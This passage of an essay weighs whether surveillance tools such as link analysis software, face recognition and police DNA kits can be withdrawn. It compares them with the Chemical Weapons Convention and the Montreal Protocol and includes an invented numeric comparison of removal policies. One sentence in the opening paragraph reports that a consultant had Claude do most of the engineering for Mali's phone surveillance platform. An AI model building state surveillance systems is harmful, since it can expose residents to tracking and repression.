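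The comparison with the bomb fails more badly on the question of skills. Almost nobody except bomb designers uses their skills, so those can be lost when the designers stop work, but banks, insurers and online shops use the skills needed for link analysis every day. If police stopped using link analysis completely, plenty of people would still know how to match records and draw networks. AI models have also made some of this skill available on request. For example, a consultant had Claude do most of the engineering for Mali's phone surveillance platform.

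A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take enormous factories to make. Building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford took 45,000 workers at the peak. The scarce ingredient in a system for tracking residents is their records, which the government that wants to track them already holds.

### Removals that largely worked

Unmaking a technology requires eliminating more than the skills behind it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes unmaking a weapons complex as unravelling its materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Governments have come close to doing this with chemical weapons.

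The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, completing the destruction of all the stockpiles that member states had declared, 72,304 tonnes in total, according to the treaty's inspectorate, OPCW (2023). The American work took more than 30 years, VOA reported. The treaty had 193 members, and four countries had not joined.

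The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that use. Plastics makers can therefore keep using phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. Writers of export rules have struggled to draft a similar test for surveillance tools. The test works for chemicals because quantities and containers are evidence of purpose. For example, a factory that fills artillery shells with sarin has no peaceful explanation. Software provides no such physical evidence, since a copy of the data-analysis program i2 is the same whether it is used in a fraud office or a detention camp.

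Syria shows how the system fails when a member lies. It joined in 2013 and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026), but inspectors could never confirm the declaration. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the new government arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, and inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, which killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW does not expect there will ever be a fully accurate declaration. *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (L'Orient Today, 2026) reports that the OPCW has since verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first in Syria since 2014.

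Assad's forces also used chlorine, in Douma in 2018. No treaty can remove chlorine, because water companies need it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to the removal of chemicals that did harm without anyone misusing them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosols, and damaged the ozone layer when they escaped. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances. Manufacturers could agree to the phase-out because chemists found other gases that did the same jobs, and because a modest number of large firms made most of the chemicals. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

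Detecting violations was easy in one respect, because banned gases can be measured in the air without searching factories. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

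The removal is still incomplete. The protocol exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape and that production would fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) now estimate that about 3.6 percent escapes. Use as raw material rose 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and the emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by seven years. Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* explains that part of the growth comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs. Susan Solomon, one of the scientists, says in an account published by MIT that this exempt use is almost the only reason anyone still produces these substances. An exemption for "legitimate" surveillance might grow in a similar way.

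The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs as well, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

These cases suggest four conditions for removing a technology: people can separate the harmful product from the useful one, benign users have a substitute, outsiders can detect cheating, and there are few makers. The table also applies these conditions to two police technologies.

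| Condition | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Police DNA kits | Link analysis software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable harmful product | Yes, a filled munition | Yes, a particular family of gases | No | No |
| Substitute for the benign use | Hardly needed | Yes | None as good | None as good |
| Detectable cheating | Mostly, if the member cooperates | Yes, from the air | Partly, through orders for supplies | No |
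| Few makers | Yes, mainly states | Yes | Fairly few | No, any competent team |

DNA kits come closer to meeting the conditions than software does, because laboratories must keep buying them from a limited number of firms. But the benign use has no substitute, which is a serious obstacle.

### Partial removals of surveillance technology

Companies, cities, the European Union and American regulators have each removed some face recognition from use, but nobody has tried to eliminate it worldwide.

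On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon suspended police use of its own product two days later, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

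IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition product in 2020, but it was a minor supplier, and specialist firms such as NEC and Idemia continued to serve the police. IBM also kept some of the capability. In 2023 journalists reported that it had won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a system that matches fingerprints and photographs for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system could not process video, and so could not pick faces out of a crowd, and that the contract was consistent with its 2020 promise. That is a fair reading of "general-purpose", though many people who welcomed the promise probably understood it more broadly.

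In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its own departments to use face recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. Within months San Francisco had to amend its law because the wording appeared to outlaw staff iPhones that unlock with the owner's face. The bans ended city contracts for the technology and kept some cities from starting to use it, but they did not bind other police forces. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force.

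Some bans on police use of facial recognition did not last. Virginia restricted local police use in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 and relaxed it in July 2022, during a rise in violent crime, to allow searches for suspects in serious cases. In 2025 the Washington Post found that a private camera network had been sending New Orleans officers live alerts about wanted people, which the relaxed rule did not permit.

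The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited using AI to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage, to infer a person's race, religion or politics from biometric data, or to predict that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding trafficking victims, preventing an imminent attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they normally need independent approval first.

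These rules remove several lawful markets inside the EU. Police can still search recorded video after an event, under stricter conditions, and the Act does not apply to systems used solely for national security. The Act would have covered little of the IJOP, because most of the Xinjiang rules were simple conditions and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include rules written entirely by people. A government could also claim the national security exemption for the whole platform.

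American regulators have gone further by ordering companies to destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, the company had to delete the models and algorithms built with those pictures, along with some of the pictures. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The agency barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and ordered it to delete the system's images and any algorithms derived from them.

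Deleting a whole model works better than trying to train one skill out of it. But Everalbum, which was ordered to delete models built with its customers' photos, said it had already released a new model in September 2020 that was trained without them. The company, by then renamed Paravision, lost an old version and kept its engineers, methods and business customers. Such orders punish the misuse of data and remove the profit from it, as intended. They cannot stop a police force from training a model on its own footage, and they would not remove copies that strangers had already downloaded.

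### What legitimate users would lose

Removing a technology entirely would do the most harm where investigators have little else to go on. When Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition in 2020, it made exceptions for organisations such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics, whose tools help find trafficking victims in online advertisements. A victim may have a false name and a changing phone number, so the face may be the only stable clue. Fraud is similar, because a detective can learn little from one transfer and the pattern appears only when someone connects hundreds of them.

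Critics of governments also use these tools. ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published the China Cables, used link analysis on the 11.5 million documents in the Panama Papers to connect politicians to offshore companies.

Removing DNA kits would harm victims of repression along with other people. DNA analysis has identified nearly 7,000 of the roughly 8,000 men and boys whom Bosnian Serb forces killed at Srebrenica in 1995. By 2020, DNA tests in the United States had cleared about 375 people of crimes they did not commit. Doctors use the same kind of kit after a bone marrow transplant to check how much of the patient's blood comes from the donor.

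The loss to open research is harder to count. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru could find this out because they were free to collect and label photographs and run them through products on open sale. Withdrawing research material can also burden only the scientists who respect the withdrawal. Microsoft took down a set of about ten million photographs of well-known people in 2019, but copies stayed online and other researchers went on using them.

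### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A company sells link analysis software to 1,000 fraud and trafficking squads, and each squad solves one extra case a month because of it. The company also sells the software to 10 police forces that use it for repression, and each force detains 100 extra people a month as a result. The comparison covers five years, starting before any of the 10 forces has installed the software.

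- **Full removal.** Nobody may have the software. The squads obey the law and lose 1,000 cases a month for the whole period. All 10 forces lose it too, until they build or buy a replacement.
- **A ban on certain buyers.** The company refuses the 10 forces, but four get copies through resellers. Paperwork and mistaken refusals cost 20 squads their access.
- **Hosted only.** The software stays on the company's machines. One force gets an account by posing as a private firm, and the company shuts out the other nine. Another 100 squads cannot use it, because their rules forbid them to put case files on an outside computer.

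| Measure | Cases lost | Detentions prevented if replacement takes 6 months | If it takes 24 months | If it takes 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal | 60,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Ban on certain buyers | 1,200 | 3,600 | 14,400 | 36,000 |
| Hosted only | 6,000 | 5,400 | 21,600 | 54,000 |

The time the repressive forces take to find a substitute almost entirely determines how many detentions are prevented, but it doesn't affect how many cases are lost. Hosting leaves 4,800 more cases unsolved than the ban on buyers, and prevents 300 more detentions for each month the forces go without a substitute. If one detention counts as much as one unsolved case, hosting is the better choice only when replacement takes more than 16 months. If a detention counts four times as much, as someone considering months in a camp might well judge, the threshold falls to four months.

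Full removal compares poorly with hosting. It leads to 54,000 more cases and prevents 100 more detentions a month until the forces find a substitute. If they found none in five years, preventing one detention would have to matter more than preventing nine cases for full removal to be worth it. If they found one after six months, it would have to matter more than preventing 90. The example also assumes that every copy disappears, which favors full removal.

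Different assumptions would change these thresholds. Four leaks out of 10 may be too few for a ban that relies on resellers, given what happened to Polaroid and Thermo Fisher. The speed of substitution also varies widely. Camera makers replaced Huawei's chips within a few years, while Unit 8200's archive left Microsoft's servers within days. A hosted service may slow substitution, because a customer or reseller who never holds the program has less to imitate than Landasoft had.

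### Restraint before release

All these measures begin after a technology is on sale. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) explained why this is usual. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is part of the economy, and change is "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). His example was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

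The history of i2 fits this pattern well. In 1990 it was a small company in Cambridge that could easily have changed its charting program, but nobody there could have foreseen the repression in Xinjiang. By 2015 people in well over a hundred countries were using the program, and a reseller had learned to copy it.

The dilemma is weaker for a particular installation than for a technology as a whole. In April 2015, some two years before the mass referrals to the camps, Landasoft advertised software for detaining people before they had caused trouble. An official in Washington began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in early 2016. People with the power to act could have known enough in time, but they lacked mainly the will or a workable rule. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the conditions for adequate knowledge and adequate control as often in tension, which allows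 for exceptions like this one.

The case for holding a technology back is strongest where release cannot be undone and the harmful use is already easy to imagine. In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built software that finds a person's name from a photograph and had decided not to release it. Google kept to that decision, but a small company, Clearview AI, scraped billions of photographs from the web and was selling a similar service to American police by 2019. Few legislatures used the roughly eight-year delay to pass a law on face recognition, so much of its benefit was lost.

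Since better forecasts are unlikely to solve the problem, Collingridge advised making decisions that people can easily reverse when they turn out to be wrong. For software, that favours starting with a hosted service. A company can later release copies or model weights if the hosted version causes little harm, but it cannot take them back once they are released. Hospitals and journalists who need a private copy would have to go without one while the company waits.
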